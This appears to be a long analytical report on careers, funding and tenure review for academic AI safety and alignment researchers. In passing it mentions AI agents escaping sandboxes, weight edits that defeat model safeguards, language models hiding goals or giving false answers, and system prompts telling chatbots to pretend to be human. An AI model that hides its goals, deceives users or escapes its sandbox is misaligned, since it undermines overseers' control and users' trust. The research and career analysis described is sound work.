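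Alex Damian, another Kempner fellow, works on machine learning theory and starts this fall at MIT, with a joint appointment in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. He and his colleagues recently estimated the Hessian spectrum of a language model during training and found a structure he called surprising.

The Hessian describes how curved the loss is, where the loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Write L(w) for the loss at weights w. For a small change d in the weights,

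L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the slope and H is the Hessian. The spectrum is the set of H's eigenvalues, each of which gives the curvature in one direction. Curvature limits how fast a model can learn. In the simplest case, each training step of size η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ is 50 and η is 0.03, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot but get closer each time. If η is 0.05, the factor is −1.5, and every step takes them further away.

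For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so nobody can write it out, and even estimating its spectrum is an achievement. John describes the aim as a simplified model of training that is both mathematically manageable and accurate. Alignment researchers would like such a model too, because it might help them predict when training produces a goal nobody wanted, which is the question the Chalmers postdocs are meant to work on. But a mathematics department can value Damian's research without considering alignment, and nothing in the announcement suggests that MIT took alignment into account.

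Zhouxing Shi of UC Riverside is closest to the older tradition of formal methods. His *Recruitment* page offers prospective students projects in trustworthy AI, in combining AI with formal methods, and in training language models to reason. He doesn't list safety or alignment as a research area.

Formal methods can give robustness a precise meaning. Suppose a simple classifier calculates a score of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and accepts anything above zero. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 3. If an attacker can change each number by at most 0.1, the score can drop by at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, to 2.5. No attack of that size can work, including attacks nobody has thought of. This proof is a stronger result than a thousand failed attacks, but the method applies only to properties someone can write down exactly. Real networks also have many layers, and a researcher has to carry such limits through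 all of them without the limits becoming too loose to prove anything.

### Alignment in an information school

In August 2026 the information school at the University of Texas at Austin introduced Chan Young Park under the heading "Aligning AI with Diverse Human Values" (UT Austin iSchool, *Chan Young Park, Jiaxin Pei Add to iSchool's Human-Centered AI Expertise*, 2026). Park calls her own work "alignment", but she says "there is no average human" and objects that most researchers optimise for one.

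Suppose half the users of a chatbot want answers with a bluntness of 2 out of 10, and the other half want 8. A model that minimises the average squared distance from what people want will answer with a bluntness of 5, which nobody asked for. Inverse reinforcement learning can have the same problem if it pools data from people who want different things and treats them as one person.

Park's ValueScope project measures what online communities want. It uses the "return potential model" from sociology, which plots a group's approval against how much of a behaviour someone shows. The peak of the curve shows the preferred amount, and the way approval falls away from the peak shows the strength of the norm. Two forums might both like a moderate amount of sarcasm, but one might ignore a very sarcastic post while the other votes it down heavily. Park and her colleagues train reward models on such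 votes. They found that around the 2020 US election, communities on both sides of politics came to value humour and supportiveness more, and later drifted back.

Votes are an imperfect guide to values, since a community can reward cruelty or vote for what its loudest members like. A model that follows local norms closely might pick up the bad ones. The work is still alignment research, in the sense of making a system pursue what its users intend. It differs greatly from the study of deceptive or uncontrollable AI, and the school classifies it as human-centered AI.

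Jiaxin Pei, whom the school hired at the same time, studies whose interests an AI agent serves. His team examined the system prompts of commercial products, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. Many contained instructions that went against users' interests, such as collecting too much personal information or pretending to be human. A definition of alignment that mentions "designers or users" tends to obscure this conflict between the designer's goals and the user's. The conflict is also close to the principal-agent problem in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. But Pei doesn't call this work alignment or safety in the announcement, and he also works on other subjects, such as how much AI agents cost to run.

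### Comparing the labels

Of the nine, Andriushchenko, who leads a group at a research institute, has the most explicit safety label. The most traditional computer science appointments, Shi's and Damian's, came under other labels. Casper and Park both describe their work in terms close to safety or alignment, and both got American posts outside computer science departments. These nine examples were chosen for their variety, so they can't establish that computer science departments resist safety or alignment labels. MIT's computer science faculty hired Hadfield-Menell in 2021 with "value alignment" in the announcement.

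The cases do support a narrower claim, that a candidate can be hired under an established field's label without a safety argument. Interpretability was enough for Saphra's new post and machine learning theory for Damian's, at least as the Kempner Institute presents them. Casper had a coherent case based on technical safeguards combined with public policy. No university department in these cases clearly hired someone on the strength of safety work alone. Andriushchenko comes closest, but he also had a prize-winning thesis in machine learning.

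Wills's totals would leave out any advertisements that led to Casper, Park and Pei's posts in policy and information schools. If more safety researchers find jobs in such schools, a fall in computer science advertising will exaggerate how much their job market has shrunk. But a computer scientist who moves to a policy school loses colleagues who can check a proof or share a computing cluster, unless a second affiliation provides them.

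The regional pattern is the weakest. All three people whose groups have safety or alignment in their names are in Germany or Denmark. This may be because research institutes often appoint someone to start a named group, or it may only reflect which examples are easy to find. Many groups elsewhere use the same words, including the one at MIT where Casper trained. In Canada, Krueger's job title is milder than his agenda. None of the nine works in Britain or Asia, where hiring could follow a different pattern.

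### Berkeley's class of 2026

Looking at a whole class of graduates is one way to find some of the people who don't become professors. The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, or BAIR (2026), published short descriptions of 37 people finishing doctorates this year, including what each was doing next or looking for. The introduction lists AI safety among the class's subjects.

"Safety" appears in three of the 37 research descriptions and "alignment" in none.

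| Destination | All 37 graduates | The three who mention safety |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty post | 2 | 0 |
| Company or start-up | 18 | 1 |
| Postdoc or fellowship | 3 | 0 |
| Still looking | 11 | 2 |
| Unclear or not given | 3 | 0 |

The two faculty posts went to Haozhi Qi and J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira, neither of whom mentions safety. Qi works on robot hands and is joining both Amazon and the University of Chicago. Zamfirescu-Pereira studies how people design things with AI and is joining UCLA's computer science department.

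Of the three who do, only Niklas Lauffer uses the term "AI safety". His advisers were Russell and Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier advised Sadigh. He has studied the risks that arise when several AI agents interact, and he is going to Google DeepMind. Sampada Deglurkar works on safety guarantees for robots, cars and aircraft, and Wei-Jer Chang on rare, dangerous situations in traffic and other human environments. They both use "safety" in the sense it has long had in control engineering. Both were still looking for jobs and listed research scientist or similar roles, not faculty posts.

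Including related labels doesn't change the result much. Six other graduates describe their work with some form of the word "interpret", such as "interpretability" or "interpretable AI". One is going to a car company, another to a trading firm and a third to an unnamed company. A fourth, Zhe Fu, has a fellowship at Stanford and is also looking for faculty jobs. The other two are looking for research positions. Hanlin Zhu, another of Russell's students, worked on reasoning in language models and is joining OpenAI.

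These numbers are too small to show a penalty for the safety label. Only two of the 37 people reported faculty posts, and if those two were picked at random, there would be about an 84% chance that neither was among the three who mention safety. The list also covers a single lab in a single year, near the companies that pay the most for these skills. The descriptions are only a few sentences long, so a graduate who cares about safety could easily leave the word out.

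Counting professors at graduation also misses those hired later. Saphra spent three years at the Kempner Institute before she went to Boston University, and Damian spent one there before MIT. Eve Fleisig, whose Berkeley research is on making language models reliable and reducing the harm they do to different groups of users, is going to a postdoc at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where Fisac is also affiliated. She isn't one of the three because her description uses neither "safety" nor "alignment", but she is among the most likely in the class to apply for a faculty job in a neighbouring field in the next few years.

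## Who pays for safety posts, and why some professors work at AI companies

A university may pay a professor for 30 years after giving them tenure, whereas a research grant usually runs out within about five. Donors who care about AI safety have mostly given grants, which go to people who already have a job and pay for doctoral students, postdocs and engineers. To create a permanent job, a donor has to give much more or persuade the university to take on the salary.

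### The price of a chair

Universities traditionally pay for permanent posts with endowments. They invest a gift and spend a small part of it each year, so the money should last indefinitely. When Michael and Hilary Ashall endowed a chair in AI, the University of Oxford matched their donation from its own fund and said the combined sum would pay for the position in perpetuity.

The price of an endowed chair varies a lot. The software company SAP gave $2 million for an AI chair at UC Irvine in 2025. The Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence at Toronto cost $20 million (presumably Canadian dollars), half from Google and half from the university, according to U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI*. If each university spends 4% of its chair's endowment a year, Irvine gets $80,000 and Toronto gets $800,000. Irvine's sum is well below the salary of a junior research scientist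 at Berkeley, so the gift probably tops up a salary the university already pays. Toronto's could support a professor and a research group.

No endowed chair seems to have "AI safety" in its title, although one could easily be missed because universities announce chairs one at a time. The closest by name is a professorship in responsible AI at Michigan State University's business school. The technology executive Manoj Saxena gave $1 million to establish it, according to the university's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence*.

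The closest examples by research area are two chairs at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, created by a 2019 gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announces that Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both AI safety researchers, will hold them for five years. The chairs gave them a part in setting the institute's research agenda but didn't add a safety researcher to the faculty, because both were already associate professors of computer science at Toronto.

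The Toronto case also complicates Byrnes's objection that a university would redirect a safety chair to its own purposes. The institute's remit was the ethical and social implications of technology in general, but its incoming director, the computer security researcher David Lie, made AI safety one of his top priorities. The loose terms that allowed this move towards safety could equally allow a move away from it. The terms of an endowed professorship at Binghamton University, for example, make AI the initial focus but leave the engineering college some flexibility.

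### What safety donors have bought

The Future of Life Institute offers professors funding for graduate students and postdocs who work on AI existential safety. It also runs doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency developer, and tells applicants to find a mentor through its list of professors. Both schemes depend on professors whose salaries someone else pays.

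Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, followed the same pattern at Berkeley. Its two main grants to CHAI totaled roughly $17 million over ten years, none of it for a new professorship. The grants supported students and researchers for a decade, while a roughly similar sum at Toronto funded one permanent chair. A donor who expects advanced AI within 15 years has good reason to prefer the Berkeley approach, since paying a professor's salary in 2070 would be of little use if that forecast is right.

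In 2022, however, Krueger estimated that he would spend only about $1 million a year as a professor. So much money was available for safety then that he thought it worth considering how to spend $10 million or more a year, which made him reconsider academia.

Companies also give money, sometimes in much smaller amounts. In July, NYU (2026) announced that its Alignment Research Group had received an unrestricted $25,000 from Microsoft, enough to pay a Berkeley research scientist for about two months. The group received the money when it joined an alliance of outside groups that test AI systems for weaknesses.

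Nvidia's contribution in Britain is much larger, but it consists of computing power. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the chipmaker will provide $50 million worth a year for five years. The recipients include Imperial College London and a laboratory jointly founded by Imperial, Oxford and UCL. Imperial hadn't said which projects or departments would benefit. Computing power lets researchers run larger experiments, but the university still has to find money for their salaries.

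### The large gifts of 2026

Most of the money from large AI gifts to universities this year went to other purposes. Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.’s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026) describes nine major gifts. The largest, $750 million from Michael and Susan Dell to the University of Texas at Austin, is mainly for a medical centre. Three others are more relevant to faculty hiring.

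In May, USC (2026) announced $200 million from the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary, to recruit AI researchers in health, security, business and the arts. The university's president told the Los Angeles Times, in *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member*, that he also wanted scholars who use AI in other fields, but he didn't disclose how many people he would hire. In the same article, Stevens acknowledged that AI could be very destructive in the wrong hands and said that universities should understand the necessary safeguards. His interview remarks show some interest in safety, but safety wasn't a stated purpose of the gift.

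UW–Madison received $100 million in gifts for a new College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence, which opened in July. The college plans to hire 50 new professors, but the university lists these posts under its own investment of more than $50 million a year. It says the gifts help it recruit and support faculty quickly. The gifts equal less than two years of the university's investment. The university says the new faculty will help it deal with trust, fairness, privacy and sustainability.

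The University of Chicago will use $50 million from Rika and Joe Mansueto to start a matching campaign. The campaign aims to raise nearly $200 million to "recruit, retain, and support" 20 scholars, or just under $10 million each. At that rate, the Mansuetos' gift would cover about five. The word "retain" suggests that some of the 20 may already work at Chicago. The university wants people who excel at using computational thinking in their own disciplines, from medicine to the humanities.

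| University | Gift | Faculty posts | Closest wording to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | $200 million | Number undisclosed | Security; human values and agency |
| Wisconsin–Madison | $100 million | 50, under the university's own investment | Trust, fairness and privacy |
| Chicago | $50 million, to attract matching gifts | 20, if the campaign succeeds | Human responsibility |

None of the three announcements gives AI safety or alignment as a purpose. Wisconsin's wording is the most useful to a safety researcher, because it could easily cover a search in trustworthy AI. Chicago's is a harder fit, because alignment researchers study AI itself rather than use it to study something else. But Chicago expects some of the 20 hires to hold joint appointments in computer science, mathematics or statistics. Sharon Li at Wisconsin and Victor Veitch at Chicago, who are both on the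 Future of Life Institute's list, could speak in favor of a safety candidate.

### New York's centre at Binghamton

New York has put public money into a centre whose purposes include safety. In January, the State University of New York (SUNY) announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) lists $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state university system.

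According to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the gift covers the centre's leadership, faculty researchers and research, while the public money pays for the building and equipment. One of the centre's four themes is safety and security, and another is "values alignment", which includes fail-safes to prevent harmful or unexpected behaviour. But Binghamton's examples of its existing AI research also include cyberbullying, clickbait and robots for visually impaired people, so the centre could define responsible AI very broadly.

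Governor Kathy Hochul launched the centre on 10 November as a statewide network of more than 80 scientists. They will stay at their home institutions (*New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*, 2026), so these are not new jobs. The state also plans to recruit nationally in areas including formal verification, the behaviour of autonomous systems, and understanding models and aligning them with intended goals. Public recruitment plans rarely include alignment.

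It is unclear how many posts will follow or whether any will be tenure-track. In January, SUNY promised an immediate national search for leaders and affiliated faculty. Ten months later, the centre had two interim directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia. If the centre spent the $30 million over ten years, it would have $3 million a year, enough for about three groups of the size Krueger expected to run. Permanent professors would need a longer funding commitment, probably from the universities that employed them.

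The state has paid for faculty posts more directly before. UAlbany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* describes 27 new posts made possible by $5.2 million from a SUNY-wide hiring initiative. They cover AI in fields such as public health, education and homeland security. Binghamton University advertised an "AI and Society" post for September 2026 whose list of areas starts with AI safety, but no similar evidence links that post to the new centre's money.

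### One year at a time

UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a safety post without a permanent source of money. The job is full-time, pays between $124,200 and $156,000, and lasts one year. Berkeley may extend it, depending on the researcher's performance and "continuation of appropriate funding".

Like a professor, the researcher leads several projects, sets research directions, publishes papers and mentors doctoral students. Most of the topics, such as reinforcement learning, planning and interpreting learned representations, are established subjects within AI, so they would also look familiar to a machine learning committee.

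The timing is awkward for someone who wants a professorship next. A researcher who started in April 2026 would have six months to produce anything new before applications opened, around October, for jobs beginning in autumn 2027. Even if the researcher got an offer, the contract would end in April 2027, several months before the new job began, unless Berkeley extended it.

Other fixed-term posts last longer but include teaching. Binghamton University's *Research Educator* (2025) advertises a three-year, renewable post outside the tenure track for someone to start a programme on AI and society. The holder is a research assistant professor and teaches undergraduates through research.

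Krueger saw the appeal of running a group at Cambridge without a tenure-track post or teaching duties. The job would be less secure, but he thought reliable outside funding would probably help a lot with that. He had found teaching less work than he expected, though marking and his other duties took more.

His solution works only as long as the funder stays interested. A tenured professor who loses a grant may have to stop taking students, but keeps a salary and can apply for another grant the following year. A researcher on Berkeley's terms could also lose the job. This risk is especially high in safety research because the field has depended on a small number of donors. If one of them changed priorities, several researchers could lose their funding at once.

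### Professors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Some professors keep their university title while working at an AI company. Sam Bowman is officially an associate professor of data science, linguistics and computer science at New York University. An older NYU page dates the start of his research leave to summer 2022, and NYU's *Sam Bowman* page lists the leave as lasting until at least spring 2025. On his own site, Bowman calls the leave "long-term", gives no end date, and describes his current work as technical AI safety at Anthropic.

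His position in NYU's Alignment Research Group is less clear. Bowman writes that he led it from 2022 to 2024, so he was on leave for most of that time. But NYU still named him as one of the group's leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren, in the July announcement of Microsoft's gift. Bowman's account is more likely to be right, since NYU may have reused an old description.

Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud were both working at Anthropic when the University of Toronto gave them their five-year chairs. The announcement is undated and doesn't mention leave, so we can't tell from it whether either still works at Anthropic or how they divided their time. Anca Dragan, who helped to start CHAI, is director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The profile doesn't specify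 how much of her time she spends at Berkeley.

The Future of Life Institute's list of 63 faculty members includes Bowman, Grosse and Dragan but gives only their university posts. Some titles on the list are also out of date, such as Krueger's at Cambridge. A student using the list to find a supervisor could therefore write to a professor who isn't taking students.

### What the company offers and what the university loses

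None of these profiles gives a reason for the move, but access to models is an obvious one. Companies decide what outsiders may see, and they may have their most advanced systems for months before anyone else can use them. New York's centre will probably have this problem. Morrisett told CBS News that he wanted to adapt formal methods to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them (CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A safety employee may be able to examine a model before release and persuade colleagues to change it.

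The most visible loss is in supervision. During his leave, Bowman continued to advise research at NYU but didn't accept new students. Krueger guesses that a professor trains ten researchers in five years and someone in industry trains three. At those rates, a professor who spent four years at a company would train between five and six fewer researchers. The loss could be smaller in Bowman's case, because he has led a research group at Anthropic and his colleagues at NYU kept the alignment group going.

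Independence is harder to measure. Duvenaud, who was working at Anthropic, hoped that the Toronto institute would make its members "equipped and credible" when governments needed help with decisions about AI. Those decisions could affect Anthropic's business. There is no sign that this changed his advice, and experience inside a company could well improve it. But a minister would have reason to ask who was paying him, a concern that wouldn't arise with a professor who had no company job.

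Grosse defended academic research while he held both jobs. He said universities are good places for fundamental questions and for forward-looking work that may not be on "a company's critical path" but could help safety efforts at many organisations. A professor with both jobs could reasonably use the company job for experiments that need the company's models, and the university job for work that no single company has much reason to fund.

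David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern, doubts that companies and universities are as compatible as they seem in good times. He spent 20 years making products in industry before becoming an academic. Bau (2025) argues in *Freedom and Purpose* that a rich company can feel like a university with more money, and a rich university department can feel like a start-up with more freedom. Under pressure, he argues, each gives up what it needs least. Companies protect their money, equipment and staff, and restrict what researchers may publish or work on. Professors protect their freedom to publish, speak and teach, even if they have to go without expensive equipment.

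Bau thinks this has already happened in AI. He writes that large corporate labs, which until recently let researchers choose their own directions, now require secrecy and work that creates economic value. He sees nothing wrong with that, and says he loved working in industry. But he argues that students shouldn't choose a company because they expect its current freedom to last.

Bau thinks universities exist to help students and society work out what they want. Companies provide things that customers value, but people first have to decide what they want, which Bau thinks is much harder than economists usually assume. It takes knowledge of the world, of oneself and of the likely consequences of a choice. Universities can help only if people believe them, so he warns academics against exaggerating their results or adjusting their teaching to suit wealthy funders. This warning applies equally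 to safety philanthropy and to Google.

Bau's essay is a personal argument and gives no data on how often companies block safety research or how often professors resist their donors. The argument also applies best to tenured professors, who can give up money to keep their freedom because they will still have a salary, while a research scientist on a one-year contract can't do the same.

Leave gives a professor some protection against the change Bau describes. If the company restricts the research too much, a professor on leave from a tenured post can resign and return to it. That protection may weaken as the leave gets longer, because the professor's students graduate, grants end and colleagues take over the group.

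## What tenure review rewards as the first openly safety-focused professors reach it

Only tenured professors can count on having a job to return to after taking leave to work at an AI company, and many of those who openly work on safety don't have tenure yet. On the Future of Life Institute's list, 28 of the 54 people with ordinary professorial titles are assistant professors. For those on a tenure track, most of the people voting in their tenure review will work on something other than safety.

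### A tenure case, step by step

MIT is a natural example because its announcement of Hadfield-Menell's hiring mentioned "value alignment". The exact rules for his case aren't public. His department, electrical engineering and computer science (EECS), reports jointly to the School of Engineering and the College of Computing, according to MIT AeroAstro's *The tenured engineers of 2026* (2026). The college keeps its promotion standards behind a login, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Faculty Resources*. But the MIT School of Science describes its procedure in detail in *Information on the School of Science's standards and processes for faculty promotions*. That school includes mathematics, one of the two departments that appointed Damian.

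Under MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty*, a professor can normally spend no more than eight years there without tenure. Two promotions usually fall within that time. For the first, to associate professor without tenure, the department must judge that the candidate is making satisfactory progress and shows promise. The second brings tenure and "reflects achievement of first-rank status". The School of Science expects research that makes the candidate a national and international leader, and excellence in teaching, mentorship and service.

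If Damian follows the school's normal schedule, his tenure clock started on 1 July 2026. He would submit his material for the first promotion in late spring 2030, and the university would consider him for tenure during the 2032–33 academic year. If it turned him down, he would find out before that year ended and could stay for one more year.

The candidate supplies most of the dossier, including a CV, a research statement of two to four pages, a shorter statement on teaching, mentoring and service, a one-page summary for non-specialists, and up to five papers, which can be preprints. The CV lists former students and postdocs with their current employers, and may list shared datasets and reusable code.

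The department then collects the letters a tenure case needs, at least 12 from outside MIT and five from inside. The outside writers must have tenure or an equivalent position and an international reputation in the candidate's field. Candidates can suggest up to four to six names and list people they think would be unfair. The department head makes the final choice and never tells the candidate who wrote.

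In MIT's science departments, a committee of tenured professors reads the file and makes a recommendation. If the department head wants to proceed, the tenured faculty discuss the case and hold an advisory vote. The head then presents the case to the dean and the heads of the other science departments, who also vote. If the dean supports it, it goes to the Academic Council and finally to the executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the governing board. The case can stop at any stage.

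In the later stages of tenure review, chemists and biologists may vote on a machine learning theorist's case. Few of them could judge the papers themselves, so they rely on the outside letters and on how well the department head explains the work.

### The profession's advice to committees

The Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 North American departments, laboratories and companies, has advised committees to read fewer publications more carefully. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* (Friedman and Schneider, 2015) recommends judging tenure candidates on their three to five most important publications, which can include software and other artifacts, and candidates for hiring on their top one or two. Friedman and Schneider's committee interviewed the heads of more than 75 academic and industry units before making these recommendations.

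In the association's newer guidance, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) also recognise several kinds of contribution: engineering work that makes something newly possible, empirical work that demonstrates a phenomenon, methods that help other researchers, and theory, including new insights and frameworks. They consider a conference's reputation useful but not conclusive evidence of a paper's quality.

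Departments don't have to follow any of this. The association was still arguing against counting papers ten years after Friedman and Schneider's memo, which suggests that many committees still count them. Amato and colleagues describe an increase in counting, and think it may contribute to plagiarism, trivial papers and groups of reviewers who approve each other's work. The School of Science's limit of five papers fits the association's advice, but its letter writers also receive the candidate's CV, which lists all their publications.

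### How the products of safety research fit

Safety researchers produce much more than conference papers. The table groups their main outputs under the headings that Amato and colleagues and the School of Science use.

| Output | Where it would usually count | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Research | Letters explaining what it changed |
| Benchmark or evaluation | Research | Use by other groups |
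| Negative result | Research | Proof that the method could have found something |
| Code or dataset | Research, or service if the work is mostly upkeep | An original idea behind it |
| Government or international report | Service; possibly research at a policy school | A statement of who wrote what |
| Forum post | Nowhere by itself | A later peer-reviewed version |
| Advice to officials | Service | A rule or standard that it influenced |
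| Supervision | Mentoring | Students' papers and later jobs |
| New course | Teaching | Observation by colleagues; use of the materials elsewhere |

Benchmarks do better under this advice than their reputation might suggest. If other researchers adopt a test for dangerous abilities, the test is a contribution to method even if it involves no new algorithm. But Amato and colleagues warn that software can be widely used without containing a significant intellectual contribution, and the same is true of benchmarks. For example, anyone could write a list of 500 harmful questions, but it might spread quickly because every company needs a refusal rate to report.

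Departments that hire in security may be particularly receptive to tools. UC San Diego's listing for a post in AI systems and security, *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* (2025), especially encourages applicants who have built tools or artifacts. This is a hiring preference, but the faculty who hire will probably also vote on tenure.

Negative results are harder to publish. A team that spends a year looking for hidden goals in a language model and finds none may have learned that the model is honest, or only that its method is weak. To tell which, it would need to plant a goal in a similar model and show that the method finds it. Researchers who attack safeguards have an easier time because breaking one is a positive result, as when Casper shows that a small change to a model's weights defeats its safeguards.

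The guidance discusses preprints but not forum posts. Amato and colleagues note that a preprint may attract more citations and downloads than the reviewed version, and ask authors to link the two. An alignment researcher could treat a forum post like a preprint, then write a paper that answers the objections raised in the comments. A post that never becomes a paper might still help a tenure case if a senior researcher's letter credits it as the source of an important idea, but the letter writer would need to have read the post and be willing to cite a forum to a tenure committee.

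Reports for governments pose a different problem, because they mostly summarise other people's research. Friedman and Schneider think surveys and papers that reframe existing work can be very valuable, but that conferences with short page limits discourage them. Amato and colleagues count advice to governments and non-profits as service and ask committees to take it seriously, but a professor can't get tenure at MIT on service alone.

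Practical influence can also support a research case. MIT's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* credits Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, who builds secure computer systems, with influencing standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force and the US standards agency NIST. A safety researcher whose evaluation became part of a NIST standard could make a similar claim. The announcement doesn't show how much this influence mattered to those who voted on his promotion.

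Supervision was Krueger's main reason for becoming a professor, and the School of Science examines it closely. Its evaluators ask all of a candidate's current doctoral students and postdocs for feedback, along with those who left in the previous two years. They need at least five replies, which are confidential but not anonymous. They may also consider how many people chose to work with the candidate, what those people went on to do, and whether several left early.

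An alignment group that attracts good students could therefore strengthen a tenure case even if nobody voting on it cares about alignment. If EECS asks for similar information, Hadfield-Menell's file will list his former student Casper, now an assistant professor at Harvard.

Expected output can also vary by discipline. Friedman and Schneider note that for some fields in information schools, such as philosophy, a candidate should have a book published or in press by the time of review. A philosopher of AI who published ten conference papers, as a computer scientist might, could come up for tenure without the book the committee expected.

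### Does tenure reward the wrong research?

Some people in the safety community think universities push researchers towards short projects on current models, with a new algorithm in each paper, and away from careful testing and conceptual work. The evidence is mostly testimony from researchers, and the written rules support some parts of the complaint better than others.

Friedman and Schneider accept that good research may take two or three years to come out, and longer to have visible impact. On the schedule of MIT's School of Science, a professor who starts in July has less than four years before submitting material for the first promotion. A three-year project has to begin in the first year to be finished by then, and other researchers will have had little time to use it. MIT also reviews assistant professors even earlier, one year before their first appointment ends.

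Friedman and Schneider suggest that early reviews should give credit for unfinished work, such as prototypes, presentations and papers under revision. This would help, but some kinds of research have more to show than others when half-finished. A prototype that detects false answers 70% of the time is visible progress. Two years spent working out what it would mean for a model to have a goal might produce only notes. The review schedule therefore favours short projects on existing systems, even if no one on the committee prefers them.

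The part of the complaint about algorithms has less support in written guidance, since the association gives empirical and methodological work the same standing as engineering and theory. When a commenter made this complaint in the 2022 discussion of Krueger's views on academia, someone replied that it was a known problem and that many senior researchers disagreed with the emphasis on algorithms. If so, their tenure letters could correct it.

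But conference reviewers judge the work first. If they prefer new algorithms, a researcher who does careful evaluations will have fewer papers at top conferences, and a tenure committee that judges quality by those papers will repeat the reviewers' preference even if its members don't share it. The reviewers' preference may be one reason the conference count included so few papers on AI control or on scheming and deception. Another possible reason is that few people submit such work.

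Conceptual research is the hardest case. An argument about why training might produce a model that hides its goals could count as a new framework under the association's definition of theory. Krueger suggested making such work rigorous, but one commenter replied that a forum needs clarity, which doesn't always require rigour. Another participant thought clarity and rigour were hard to separate in AI, because an argument about "optimization" tends to stay vague until someone provides a formal definition or a detailed experiment.

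One participant also suggested that the right amount of rigour depends on the age of the idea. A new idea can start out loose, because its author mainly wants to know whether it is promising. Once the literature is large and people are talking past each other, somebody has to formalise the idea. The participant put much of the writing on mesa-optimization, the study of trained models that pursue goals of their own, at this second stage.

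Another commenter suggested requiring rigour in only half of a researcher's publications. A committee that reads three to five papers could do something similar. Three well-tested papers leave a candidate room for a speculative fourth, but if a candidate's best five are all speculative, the committee has to take much more on trust. Friedman and Schneider see a danger in short lists, though. When each paper carries more weight, researchers may take fewer risks, because one failure among five hurts them more than one among twenty.

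### Why letter writers are scarce

When a tenure committee may not understand a new subject, the usual solution is good letters. A senior researcher can explain to a department of database and network specialists why a paper on scalable oversight matters, but this works only if there are enough senior researchers who know the subject.

The Future of Life Institute's list gives an idea of the shortage of letter writers. Excluding its 28 assistant professors, it has 26 people with ordinary professorial titles, some of whom may not have tenure. Twelve letters would use nearly half of them, and the department could not ask the candidate's own colleagues or anyone with a conflict of interest. Two candidates in the same year could need almost everyone left, unless the same people wrote for both.

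The list omits many qualified people, so the real shortage is less severe. But people in a young field are also closely connected, as Hadfield-Menell's and Fisac's ties to CHAI's founders show. MIT's School of Science accepts letters from former advisers and co-authors, but it also requires some from people who are neither. Since the candidate can suggest at most six people, the department has to find at least half of the 12 letter writers itself.

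A department that doesn't know the safety field will probably look for letter writers in robotics, security or machine learning theory. They can judge whether an interpretability method works or a proof is correct, but are less able to say whether the problem was the right one to work on if AI systems become much more capable. The older field labels that helped candidates get hired therefore matter again at tenure, because they determine who judges the work.

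Amato and colleagues recommend only four or five letters for a promotion, and they strongly suggest accepting some from industry and government laboratories. Both changes would help a lot in AI safety, because many of its most experienced researchers work at companies. Some of them might already be eligible to write letters under MIT's phrase "or equivalent". But a company researcher may be an awkward judge of a professor whose work criticises that company.

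The shortage of external reviewers should ease as today's assistant professors get tenure and can write letters for the next group. Until then, candidates in the largest topics have an advantage. An interpretability researcher, for example, has many more potential reviewers than someone who works on AI control.

### Two records under two standards

In this invented example, Lena Ortiz, an interpretability researcher, comes up for tenure after six years with 15 papers on using a model's internal activity to detect its false answers. Other research groups use her software. Ruth Calder started in the same year and has seven papers on safeguards for open-weight models. She also helped write two international reports on AI risk and led the drafting of a national one.

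A computer science committee that counts papers will prefer Ortiz, who has 15, to Calder, who has seven. If it reads only the best five from each, it will ignore ten of Ortiz's papers and two of Calder's, and Calder could rank higher. Reading fewer papers helps candidates who spend part of their time on governance, provided that their best research is excellent.

Her reports will help her less, because this committee will probably count them as service. If each took six months, she spent a quarter of her six years on them. She could ask the department to treat her as an interdisciplinary researcher. Amato and colleagues recommend that departments document how they will judge people whose fields have different norms, noting that such researchers may be leaders in several communities without being prominent in any one. Calder should ask for this soon after she arrives, since it would be much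 harder to arrange in her sixth year.

A policy school might rank Calder's national report above the international reports. The School of Public Affairs at Arizona State University, for example, values impact both in the scholarly literature and in the practice of public affairs. The national report is strong evidence of impact in practice if a ministry changed a rule because of it. The international reports are weaker evidence if she was one of 90 writers and can't show what she contributed.

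Ortiz has the scholarly impact, but nothing in her record so far has affected public affairs. Her case would be stronger if a regulator had used her software to audit a chatbot. Without that, she would have to persuade economists and political scientists that a better lie detector for language models matters to government, and they would have trouble judging whether the detector was good.

The date of the work matters too. Arizona State considers all research outputs but emphasises those a professor produces after joining the school. If Calder wrote two of her reports as a postdoc, they may have helped her get the job but counted for much less when she came up for tenure.

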